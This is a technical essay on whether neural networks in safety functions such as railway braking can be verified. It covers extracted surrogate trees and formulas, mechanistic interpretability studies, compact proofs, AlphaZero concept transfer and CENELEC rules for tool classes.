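| Model | Average error on training data | Average error on the missing clumps |
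|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Extracted formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula fitted the training data less well than the network but did much better on the unfamiliar clumps. A more faithful copy of the network would presumably have reproduced its poor results there. The formula's better performance is encouraging for safety engineers, but it comes from one experiment in a field where simple laws are common. Cranmer and colleagues measured the formula's errors but did not prove limits on them. A reviewer would also have to check basic properties, such as whether the formula can divide by zero.

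One way to choose among candidate formulas is to pick the one that most reduces the logarithm of the average error for each unit of added complexity. This could cause trouble in a safety function. Suppose that two extra symbols reduce the error from 0.10 to 0.02, and another eight reduce it to 0.018. The first step scores ln(5)/2, or about 0.8, and the second only 0.013, so this method would select the shorter formula. But the developer may need the longer one if the additional eight symbols describe braking on icy rails.

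### Trees too large to review

The Pong decision tree has 769 nodes, of which 385 are leaves, and each leaf amounts to one rule. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each rule, the tree takes about 64 hours to review. The half-cheetah tree has 4,879 leaves and would take about 20 working weeks. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises VIPER for this reason. Anyone can look up which conditions led to an action, but people cannot work through a deep tree to explain what it does. A verifier can still handle such a tree, so a surrogate too large for people to review may still be suitable for proof.

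Other kinds of surrogate do not reliably solve this problem. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) extracted about 40,000 surrogates from trained controllers. These were ordinary trees, oblique trees, linear formulas and very small networks. They rewrote each surrogate as plain Python without loops and measured how long it took to run and how much text it contained.

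Trees ran fastest, because each decision follows only one path through the tree. But a small network could be shorter to read in full than a tree with a similar number of parameters. A small network offered the best compromise for landing a simulated spacecraft, while a tree did for Pong. No surrogate could solve Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 input values. Kohler and colleagues did not ask people to read the programs, so their figures are only indirect evidence of how easy the surrogates are to understand.

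Developers can try to shrink a tree after extracting it. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) starts with trees of up to 1,024 leaves. These matched the networks they were extracted from on several simple tasks but scored much lower on two simulated robots, with 5,023 instead of 8,898 on half-cheetah and 1,815 instead of 3,917 on a walking robot. The paper's most successful method removes the nodes that the controller uses least, runs the controller again, and rejects the change if the reward falls too far. On one version of the spacecraft task, a tree cut from 1,024 leaves to 32 kept about 87% of its original reward.

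Ringer and Tokic check the reward after each pruning step because some rarely used nodes are crucial. This is a serious concern for a safety function, where the rarely used branch may be the emergency stop. If a branch matters in one run out of 10,000, a few hundred trial runs will probably not reveal that it is missing. Developers who prune a safety controller should therefore prove its safety properties again after each round, as Bastani and colleagues did after correcting their tree.

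### Images and other inputs without names

All the controllers in these experiments work with named quantities, such as speed or distance. Bastani and colleagues converted Pong's images into positions and velocities before extracting a tree. Kohler and colleagues used versions of the Atari games that supply object positions. Verma and colleagues left images for later work.

A tree extracted directly from a camera network might contain conditions such as "pixel 40,312 is brighter than 0.6". Nobody could review such a tree, however short, because no requirement mentions that pixel, and the pixel will show something else if the camera moves slightly.

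For the railway camera, a developer could extract a rule that applies the brakes when there is a red signal ahead, but an engineer could have written that rule without a network. Recognising the signal is the difficult part, and it would still need a network with all its verification problems. Researchers have also tried to recover a network's algorithm from its internal workings, which might eventually let them name some of what it computes.

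### Whether the network was needed at all

Even if a tree with 31 nodes can do the job, training a network first may be useful, because people might not have found the tree without it. Once an adequate surrogate exists, the network is unnecessary in the running system.

The early experiments support this reply. TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's in all four tasks, and the difference was statistically significant in three. On the pole-balancing task, a method that trains a tree directly, with no network to imitate, reached a reward of only 104 out of 200 after 200,000 runs, while VIPER's tree achieved the maximum. Without a network to imitate, Verma and colleagues' search produced a program that took twice as long to complete the easier track, and it found no program for the harder track within 12 hours.

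This is probably because a network can label as many new examples as the tree needs, and because imitating the network gives the search for a program a clearer signal than the reward does. The reward is a less clear signal because a small change to a program can turn a fast lap into a crash.

These comparisons depend on which direct methods they include, and direct methods have improved. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) optimises trees without a teacher and finds that VIPER's trees do not offer the best performance for their size. A network may not be the best teacher either, as the stability experiment with the pole showed. A railway's existing braking calculations might teach a tree more reliably than a network could. Developers could sensibly start by training a small tree directly, because this takes little effort and may be enough.

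When a surrogate replaces the network, an assessor has less reason to care where the surrogate came from. In TR 5469's terms, the network moves to usage level B. The surrogate needs its own requirements, tests and proofs, and its fidelity to the network is evidence of safety only if somebody has already verified the network.

Traceability remains a problem even for readable code. An extracted tree might brake when v exceeds 0.537, a threshold that came from data and that no requirement explains. The developer has to justify each rule afterwards, an approach similar to the one CENELEC's clause on prototyped software allows. This is realistic for the 16 rules of the simplified Pong tree, but with several thousand rules it would probably be easier to keep the network and prove the properties that matter.

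## Reading the algorithm from the weights of larger networks

A network too large for a readable surrogate still computes its outputs from its inputs by some procedure. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover this procedure from the network's weights and internal activity. If it succeeded completely, it would answer CENELEC's objection about structure, because a reviewer could inspect a network much as they inspect code.

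To replace a code review, an account of a network would have to be complete, covering every parameter that can affect the output. It would also have to be faithful, describing how this particular network gets its results, because a surrogate model can reproduce a network's outputs while computing them differently.

The braking network can be explained in a way that meets both conditions. The network's first hidden neuron measures how far the speed figure exceeds the distance figure, its second measures how far their sum exceeds 1, and the output is the difference between these two measurements. This explanation covers all nine parameters and every possible input, and it also explains the negative braking demands.

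### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) recovered the algorithm of a network with more than 200,000 parameters in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. The network adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. It is a transformer, a type of network that processes a sequence of items and passes information between them in attention layers. It has one attention layer followed by 512 ReLU neurons.

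Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised those pairs, but it needed about 10,000 rounds of training to get nearly all the others right. By then it had learned a general method of addition that nobody had programmed into it.

The method resembles adding hours on a clock. At 9 o'clock the hour hand is at 270 degrees, and over the next 7 hours it turns another 210. The total of 480 degrees is one full turn plus 120 degrees, which is 4 o'clock. The network's dial has 113 positions instead of 12.

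1. The network turns each input into an angle and stores the angle as a sine and a cosine. For the number a, the angle is wa, where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k sets how many turns the hand makes while a runs through all 113 positions.
2. It adds the angles of the two inputs, a and b, using the standard formulas:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

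3. For each possible answer c, it turns the result back by the angle of c, which gives cos(w(a + b − c)). This equals 1 if c is the right answer.
4. It does this for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, adds the five cosines together and chooses the answer with the highest total.

With k = 1 alone, the right answer would score 1 and the next number 0.998, so a tiny error could change the result. With the five values of k weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next number scores about −2.

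Nanda and colleagues tested how well this describes the actual network. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores for the possible answers. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula with a single k explained more than 85% of the variance. They also used ablation, which means removing or replacing part of a network to see what changes. Removing any one of the five frequencies (the values of k) from the scores made the network significantly worse, while removing all the other frequencies reduced its error score by 70%. Replacing the 433 neurons with their formulas raised the error score by 3% and left the accuracy unchanged.

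A reviewer would learn a lot from this account, including what most of the neurons do. But 79 neurons lack a good formula, and the parts that the account omits affect the output, since the network works better without them. Verifying this network also doesn't require the account, because anyone can run the network on all 12,769 pairs. The account's value is in showing that people can recover an unfamiliar algorithm from trained weights.

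*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) applies the same approach to a different type of network, which reads its inputs one at a time. It finds the same kind of algorithm and confirms it by changing the weights. However, the mathematics doesn't carry over to most other tasks. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) points out that these sines and cosines are specific to modular addition. According to *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), exact analysis is difficult even for other kinds of modular arithmetic, because some operations have no known formula to look for.

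### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Developers can test every possible input for only a few networks. For the rest, an explanation would be more useful as evidence if it led to a proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) set out to show that this is possible in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. This task has about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to test them all and compare the proofs with the true accuracy, which averaged 99.92%.

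The weights show how the transformers find the largest number. The attention layer gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one smaller, so 50 gets about 12 times as much as 48. The rest of the network copies whichever number gets the most attention.

Each proof combines a mathematical argument with a calculation. The argument shows that, for any weights, a certain program never returns a figure higher than the network's true accuracy. Running that program on the actual weights gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy. The explanation determines which parts of the network the program can simplify, and the program assumes the worst case for each part it simplifies. A mistaken explanation can therefore weaken the guarantee but can't make it false.

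| Proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | About 140 trillion |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | About 34 million |
| Use the whole explanation | 70.2% | About 2 million |

The second proof doesn't have to test every input separately, because in these transformers the outputs for some inputs determine the outputs for others. Suppose a transformer returns 50 for every input that contains a 50, ends in 30 and otherwise uses only 50, 30 and 12, and that it does the same with 7 in place of 12. Then it must also return 50 for the input 50, 12, 7, 30.

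The third proof loses accuracy for much the same reason as interval bounds did on the braking network. The program finds the worst case for several parts of the network separately, although a single input may not produce all of those worst cases together. Treating the average effect of one part separately from its variation recovers some of the loss. Without this step, the guarantee is only 34.9%.

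The remaining, more serious difficulty is that the explanation ignores many small, apparently random effects. In practice these largely cancel out, but a proof has to assume that they add up in the worst way unless somebody can explain why they don't. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately before multiplying them, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small, which would make deep networks particularly hard to verify.

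A guarantee of 95% is far too weak for a safety function. It also applies to an average over all inputs, so the failures could all fall in the most dangerous situations. Developers could replace accuracy with a more relevant measure, such as the share of situations in which a train brakes hard enough, since the method works with any score. But these transformers had only one layer and no ReLU neurons. For small ReLU networks, existing verifiers can prove properties over whole ranges of inputs without an explanation of how the network works.

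*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) suggests that compact proofs may be more useful for now for grading explanations. Gross and colleagues found that proofs of similar length tended to give stronger guarantees for transformers that fitted the explanation more closely. An assessor could use this to compare two explanations of the same network.

### From a trained network to a short program

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, go a step further and turn the recovered algorithm into Python code automatically. Their method, MIPS, starts with recurrent networks, which read an input one item at a time and keep a memory between items. Suppose such a network adds two binary numbers digit by digit. It only has to remember whether there is a carry, so its memory should settle into two distinct states. MIPS converts the network into a finite state machine, which is a table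 giving the output and the next state for every combination of input and current state. It then searches for formulas that fit the table. For binary addition, these could be:

```
digit = a ^ b ^ carry
carry = (a & b) | (a & carry) | (b & carry)
```

Here `^` gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A reviewer can check both lines against all eight combinations of a, b and carry.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks. The language model GPT-4 solved 30 of them by writing programs. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 did not, so together they solved 43. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the comparison is probably a poor guide to how newer models would perform.

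A success rate of about half matters less than it would in a deployed system, because developers use the method only during development and can reject any program that fails its tests or proofs. The type of task is a greater limitation. A finite state machine suits a network whose memory has a modest number of distinct states, but a network that reads camera images has no comparably simple structure to convert.

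### The proposal to extract algorithms and prove them safe

Max Tegmark, one of the researchers behind MIPS, had already proposed a similar route for far more powerful systems. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want developers to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work) so that it provably meets requirements set by people. Training would find a solution, mechanistic interpretability would help extract it, and automated theorem provers would prove that it meets the requirements. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that no other path guarantees safety and expect advances in AI to make the work increasingly routine.

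Critics had objected to provably safe AI before this proposal appeared. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that provably safe AI is feasible. A proof about a real-world system depends on current physics, so it might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Goertzel also suspects that any design simple enough to prove safe would need an impossible amount of computing power. Another researcher quoted in the paper thinks that proving anything non-trivial about an extremely complex system is most likely impossible.

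Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal partly addresses the point about complexity. Even if nobody understands an AI system, people can require it to prove that each action it recommends is safe. The proof concerns the action, which may be much simpler than the system. For example, a train controller of any complexity could be required to prove that its next command keeps the train able to stop within the clear track ahead. The objection about physics matters little for a train, because its engineers rely on mechanics that is unlikely to change.

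Stating what to prove is harder. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely enough to define limits on what an AI system may do. The stopping rule is such a limit, but it depends on knowing how much of the track is clear. If a camera network supplies that information, the specification has the same problem as "detect every pedestrian". The proof would still be useful because only the camera network would remain unproven.

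Extracting the learned algorithm and then applying proof already works for small control functions, such as the simplified Pong controller. The proposal requires doing the same for much larger networks, so it depends on how well researchers can read them.

### Neurons with several meanings

Most of this research concerns language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Networks can store more concepts than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition. A reviewer therefore may not be able to label each neuron with one concept.

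Suppose a network represents three concepts with two neurons. "Person" has the values (1, 0), "smoke" has (−0.5, 0.87) and "rock" has (−0.5, −0.87), so neither neuron has a single meaning. To detect a person, the next layer reads the first neuron and treats negative values as zero. Smoke alone gives −0.5, so the network correctly detects no one. A person and smoke together give 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is half the usual signal for a person. The arrangement works well as long as the concepts rarely occur together, but a safety engineer would also want to know what happens when they do.

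In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) deal with superposition by training a substitute for the model's neuron layers. The substitute has up to 30 million units, called features, but only around a hundred are active for each token. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept. In one example, the model is given the N of the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" and completes it. Features for the first letters of the last three words lead to a feature for saying "DAG".

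The substitute makes errors, so for each text they study, Ameisen and colleagues add corrections that make its output match the original model's exactly. They also hold the attention pattern fixed, so the resulting graph shows which information reaches the end of the text but not why the attention layers moved it there. According to Neuronpedia, researchers from several organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since worked with Anthropic to replicate and extend the method.

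### Taking the weights apart

A substitute can work differently from the original, so other researchers examine the weights directly. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) reasons that if training stores a network's mechanisms in its weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) splits the weights into components that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for any one input.

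*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extends this method to a small language model with 67 million parameters. Each piece of the weights reads one pattern in the model's internal values and writes another. The model uses about 10,000 such pieces in total, but only 205 on average at any point in a text. Some have a clear role, such as responding to brackets that are still open.

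Bushnaq and colleagues also rewrote one piece of the model by hand so that the model would complete emoticons with a surprised face, and the probability of that completion rose. However, conventionally retraining a small part of the model on 947 examples made the change with fewer side effects. They call their example cherry-picked because the model had a few pieces devoted to emoticons.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead train models that are easier to read from the start. They force most of the weights to be zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models, so that each neuron has only a few connections. They then look for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that can perform a given task involving Python code.

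One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. An attention layer then copies this information to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one square bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text so far, and the model uses two if the average is high enough. If the threshold is 0.15, two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly uses two. When the list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model uses only one. Gao and colleagues predicted this kind of failure from the circuit, and both the full model and ordinary models of similar ability did fail on long lists.

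Of all this work, this example most convincingly resembles a code review, because reading the mechanism exposed a fault that ordinary tests with short lists could have missed. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of similar ability. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple, and interpreting each by hand still took roughly a day. At that rate, a thousand behaviours would take one person more than four working years.

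Counting zero weights as explained also overstates how much people understand about a sparse model. If only one weight in a thousand is nonzero, the explained share is 99.9% before anyone has explained a single nonzero weight. The fraction of nonzero weights that people can explain is a more useful measure. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one by one in sparse models, but not in ordinary models.

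### How much the accounts explain

Researchers measure this in different ways, so the figures are hard to compare.

| Method | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit tracing | Share of texts for which the substitute and the original predict the same next token | 50% |
| Parameter decomposition, all pieces | Share of its training after which the original predicted text equally well | 82% |
| Parameter decomposition, only the pieces marked as needed | The same | 12% |
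| Sparse models | Size of the circuit that reaches a fixed error on 20 tasks with two possible answers | About 16 times smaller than in ordinary models |

The 50% figure is for an 18-layer model and the largest substitute that Ameisen and colleagues trained for it. They tested only texts that the model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the figure might be higher for easier texts. Their standard procedure for making a graph readable then removes about nine tenths of its features and a fifth of the behaviour it explains, yet hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections can remain. According to Knowledge Atlas, a secondary summary of the work, only about 25% of texts yield a satisfying insight.

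The 12% for parameter decomposition exaggerates the loss, because language models learn most quickly at the beginning of training. With only the needed pieces, the model's typical probability for the correct next token falls from about 6.7% to 5.3%. That is still noticeable, and Bushnaq and colleagues describe their explanations as incomplete. Their graphs show how strongly one piece influences another but not the formula that connects them, so nobody could run the explanation in place of the model.

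*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, deliberately covers only part of a model, the concepts it is ready to put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures the average effect of internal activity on later outputs across many contexts, as MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, report that these concepts occur in a band of intermediate layers. The lens could help people notice what a model is about to report, but it doesn't inspect the weights, and it could miss a fault in processing that the model never puts into words.

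As with surrogates, high average agreement can hide rare but dangerous errors. An account can fit every input researchers studied and still be meaningless. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a false decomposition that invents a separate piece of the weights for each training example. Each piece reproduces the right output for its example, so the agreement is perfect, but the decomposition is just a lookup table and reveals nothing about new inputs.

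To rule this out, they require that the pieces an input doesn't need can be removed in any combination without changing the output. This matters because parts of a network can cancel each other out. If one part adds 0.5 to a braking demand and another subtracts 0.5, removing both changes nothing, and an engineer might conclude that neither is important. But if an input activated only one of them, that part would change the braking.

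The decomposition meets this requirement only partly. Bushnaq and colleagues used a search program to find the most damaging combination of supposedly unneeded pieces to remove, and measured how far the predictions moved from the original model's, where 0 means no difference. The difference was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320, so removing "unneeded" pieces could change the predictions drastically. In one case, the model could predict a closing bracket with only 14 pieces present, but the prediction failed completely when the search chose which of the other pieces to remove.

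Nobody has settled how strict such a test should be. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a test demanding complete resistance to the search could reject good explanations, because the search can exploit random interference that almost never matters. They suggest requiring enough resistance for the changes people realistically want to make. That standard is reasonable for research, but a safety assessor also has to consider rare combinations.

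Gao and colleagues use a different test, which sets everything outside a circuit to its average value. Their models still performed the tasks under this test, and they performed badly when only the circuit was missing. The standard target for the error was 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer if the error is the usual logarithmic score. They concede that this test is imperfect and that full confidence would need a stricter one. They also raise the possibility that more capable models do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case no readable account could pass a test of completeness.

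### What an assessor could accept

An assessor can use some results of this research without trusting the explanation behind them. If a developer reads a circuit and predicts that the model will fail on long lists, anyone can test the prediction by running the model on a long list. If the model does fail, the assessor should treat the failure like any other found by testing and expect the developer to look for similar cases. An assessor could also accept a guarantee from a compact proof after checking the mathematical argument and the program, or accept a program extracted by MIPS after it has gone through the normal lifecycle.

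An explanation on its own deserves less credit. Suppose a developer shows that a signal-reading network responds to the colour of the lamp, and that changing the internal value for colour changes the answer. This is good evidence that the network uses the colour, but it doesn't show that the network ignores everything else, such as a particular post that held most of the red signals in the training pictures. An assessor could use the finding to choose further tests, for example with signals on other posts, but not to leave tests out.

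No current analysis of a large network would justify claiming that the network contains no dangerous mechanism. Such an analysis also couldn't replace traceability under CENELEC's clause on prototyped software, because the developer would have to show that the unexplained part of the network can't affect safety. In these models, that part demonstrably affects the output. An adequate analysis of a railway camera's network is even further off, since Bushnaq and colleagues list vision models among the applications they have yet to try.

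Any credit would also apply only to the weights the developer analysed. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that, even for modular addition, networks learned different circuits when researchers changed the training settings. After retraining, the developer would therefore have to repeat the analysis, including any parts that took a researcher a day each.

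## Using only the knowledge or artefact that the model yields

A developer can also keep the network out of the running system. Retraining the network then doesn't change the system in service, and nobody has to explain the weights. People may learn something from the network and apply it themselves, or the network may produce an artefact, such as a program, a table or a proof. The safety assessment covers only this knowledge or artefact, which must be correct, and somebody must be able to establish that without relying on the network. Trees and formulas extracted from networks are examples of such artefacts, but an artefact doesn't have to imitate the network that produced it.

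This works best when a good answer is hard to find but easy to check. Suppose a railway wants its signals as close together as is safe, so that more trains can use the line. Each signal warns the driver about the next. Trains run at 40 metres per second and brake at 0.8 metres per second squared, so they need 40²/(2 × 0.8) = 1,000 metres to stop. Neighbouring signals must be at least that far apart. Fitting them around stations, junctions and bends is difficult, but a trained model might do it well. Checking its plan takes one subtraction for each pair of neighbouring signals. If two are only 950 metres apart, the railway rejects the plan and doesn't need to know why the model made the mistake.

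### A trained model as a microscope

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, has suggested using even very advanced models as instruments for studying the world. Evan Hubinger describes this idea, known as microscope AI, in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) and *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a model only to predict data, and use interpretability tools to confirm that it isn't searching for ways to achieve goals of its own. They would then use the same kind of tools to find out what the model has learned, so that people could use that knowledge to make decisions without the model ever acting.

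The proposal assumes that the tools will work on models advanced enough to contain useful new knowledge, and that developers can tell a pure predictor from a model with goals. It also assumes that people can achieve enough with the knowledge that they don't need an AI system to act for them. People would be too slow to handle emergency braking, so engineers would first have to turn the knowledge into a conventional program.

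Current interpretability tools explain models only partially, but this is much less of a problem here than in a code review. An explanation that covers a tenth of a network may still contain a new fact about brakes, which engineers can test on a real train.

### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

The clearest experiment on teaching people what a model has learned comes from chess. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game only by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that the program uses and people do not.

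Before choosing a move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the network's internal values along the continuation it preferred, z⁺, with those along one it rejected, z⁻. They represented a concept as a list of numbers v that gives the preferred continuation a higher score at every step t:

$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \;\ge\; v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

For example, if the internal values are (3, 1) on the preferred continuation and (1, 1) on the rejected one, then v = (1, 0) scores the continuations 3 and 1. The method favours lists with small entries, most of them zero, so that each concept depends on only a few internal values.

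To find the useful candidates, Schut and colleagues collected positions that fitted each concept and used them to train an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. They kept a concept only if training on it helped the weaker version with positions it had not seen, and this test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because the internal values from human games described those concepts too well for them to count as new.

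Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each player tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told the players what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying AlphaZero's play | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
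| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to a square where a pawn could chase it away, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly pointless detour makes the pawn move, which leaves Black's king less safe. White can then sacrifice the queen for a long-term advantage. The sacrifice would lose the game if the pawn were still on its original square.

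Overall, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, since the group was small and the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. Seeing AlphaZero's play may also have encouraged the players to look for strange moves in general. The experiment on people had no second group studying unrelated AlphaZero positions to test this, although the experiment on the computer student did include such a comparison.

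The published statistics are also too favourable. The average gain is 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a published standard error of 0.12. But for eight gains, three ties and two losses, with a net gain of 11 puzzles, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain could still be more than twice its standard error, so it may well be real.

The marking scheme is a bigger concern for safety engineers. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, which is reasonable in chess because AlphaZero is the better player. If engineers learned about braking from a network and took a test marked this way, they could get full marks for repeating the network's mistakes. The test would have to compare their answers with measured stopping distances instead.

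The players also learned from examples, without written rules. Schut and colleagues describe some of the concepts in words but warn that their descriptions may miss part of the meaning. An assessor can't review what a grandmaster has learned from 12 puzzles, so an engineer who learned something useful this way would have to write it down as a requirement or an algorithm before it could be used in a safety lifecycle.

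### A conjecture about knots

Once people have written the knowledge down as a formula, they can test it without the model. Symbolic regression is one way to get a formula, and it has produced one for the density of dark matter. Davies, Veličković and colleagues used a less automatic method to find a formula in knot theory, the mathematics of closed loops in space (*Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, 2021).

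Mathematicians can describe many knots both by geometric measurements, such as a volume, and by a whole number called the signature, which comes from a different branch of the theory. The researchers trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric measurements. It did much better than chance, which suggested an unknown connection. They then measured how strongly each input affected the prediction and found that three mattered most. From these, the mathematicians constructed a new quantity, the slope, and conjectured that for every knot of this type

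$$|2\,\text{signature} - \text{slope}| \;<\; c_1 \times \text{volume} + c_2$$

for some fixed numbers c₁ and c₂. Several large collections of knots agreed with the conjecture, but it was false. The researchers managed to construct knots that violate it, and then proved a corrected version that includes one more geometric measurement.

The network was valuable even though the first formula was wrong, because the proof of the final theorem doesn't depend on the network. A learned engineering formula could be wrong in the same way. For example, a formula for stopping distance could match every train in the records but fail for an unusual combination of load and gradient. Few engineering relationships can be proved like a theorem, so engineers would have to run new tests to look for such exceptions, particularly under conditions that the original data doesn't cover.

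### Code and proofs that people can check separately

A short program can be easier to check than a scientific relationship. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) trained a system called AlphaDev to build sorting routines one machine instruction at a time, rewarding it for correctness and speed. Its routine for sorting three numbers has 17 instructions, one fewer than the human version used for comparison. AlphaDev's routines were then added to the C++ library of LLVM, a widely used compiler project.

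The saving is easy to follow. Suppose the routine has already put two of the numbers, B and C, in order, so that B ≤ C. It now has to place the third number, A:

```
lowest  = min(A, B, C)
middle  = max(min(A, C), B)
highest = max(A, C)
```

AlphaDev left out an instruction that copied a value, so the first line computes only min(A, B). This makes no difference, because C can't be smaller than B.

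A reviewer can confirm that the sorting routine is correct without knowing anything about AlphaDev. The routine only compares and moves numbers, so its behaviour depends only on their order. Three numbers can be in 13 different orders, including ties, so 13 tests cover every case. For five numbers, 541 tests are enough.

The shortened part is correct only if B and C are already in order. If a programmer copied it into another program and ran it with A = 3, B = 2 and C = 1, it would return 2, 2 and 3, and the 1 would be lost. The code's documentation therefore has to state this condition, and a developer may have to work it out, since the system that found the routine doesn't necessarily supply it.

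A model can also produce proofs. If it writes a proof in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step, the model's reliability hardly matters. A proof in ordinary mathematical prose could contain errors, so a mathematician has to check it.

Somebody still has to read the statement being proved. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the braking demand is at least 0.5 for speeds of at least 0.8 and distances of at most 0.2, but mistypes the region as speeds of at least 0.8 and at most 0.2. No speed meets both conditions, so any claim about the region is true, and Lean would accept a proof for a program that never brakes. The statement is usually much shorter than the proof, so checking it is a good use of a reviewer's time.

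### How a railway standard treats tools

In railway terms, a model that only helps with development is a support tool. CENELEC sorts such tools into three classes by how they could affect the finished software. The trained models below are illustrative examples.

| Class | Effect on the software | Conventional example | Possible trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Output does not contribute to the executable code or its data | Text editor | One that flags unclear sentences in a requirement |
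| T2 | Supports tests or verification, so it can miss a fault but cannot create one | Test coverage tool | One that searches code for faults |
| T3 | Output contributes directly or indirectly to the executable code or its data | Compiler | One that writes code or plans the signal positions stored in the train's software |

IEC 61508 uses the same classes, as training material from the certification company UL (2024) explains.

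A conventional tool for managing requirements is in T1 if it can't generate code. A language model that drafts the requirements is harder to classify, because a mistake in its draft may end up in the program if nobody notices it. It seems safer to treat such a model as T3, which by definition includes indirect contributions.

T1 tools only have to suit the project. From SIL 1 upwards, developers must justify their choice of T2 and T3 tools, identify the failures each tool could introduce into its output, and plan how to avoid or handle them. For T3 tools, they also need evidence that the output meets its specification or that the project detects failures in it. CENELEC accepts several kinds of evidence, but some suit trained models better than others.

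- A history of successful use helps only if the tool stays much the same. To rely on earlier evidence for a new version, developers have to show that it is unlikely to contain significant new faults. That is difficult after retraining.
- Validating the tool means testing each function the project uses and recording the results. This could work for a model that only produces signal plans, but it is much harder for a language model that answers any request.
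- Two different tools can do the same job so that developers can compare the results. Two models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weak evidence.
- An independent tool that works on different principles can check the output. CENELEC's example is a program that checks the positions of balises, the transponders on the track that tell a train where it is, against the relevant rules. The check on signal distances works in the same way.

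For most trained models, an independent check is the best choice. The standard describes how to use an untrusted compiler. The developer must test and analyse the compiled code well enough to find the errors a faulty compiler could cause, and must not compile it again without repeating the checks. The same approach would suit code from a language model. If a developer asks the model for a new version after the review, even to fix one line, the review does not cover the new version.

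If a tool replaces a manual task, CENELEC also allows developers to check its output through the same steps as manual work. A program written by a language model can therefore go through ordinary code review, static analysis and testing with structural coverage. These methods work again because the program consists of readable decisions. However, UL summarises the IEC 61508 requirement for T3 tools as evidence that the tool itself conforms to its specification or documentation, which is difficult to provide for a language model.

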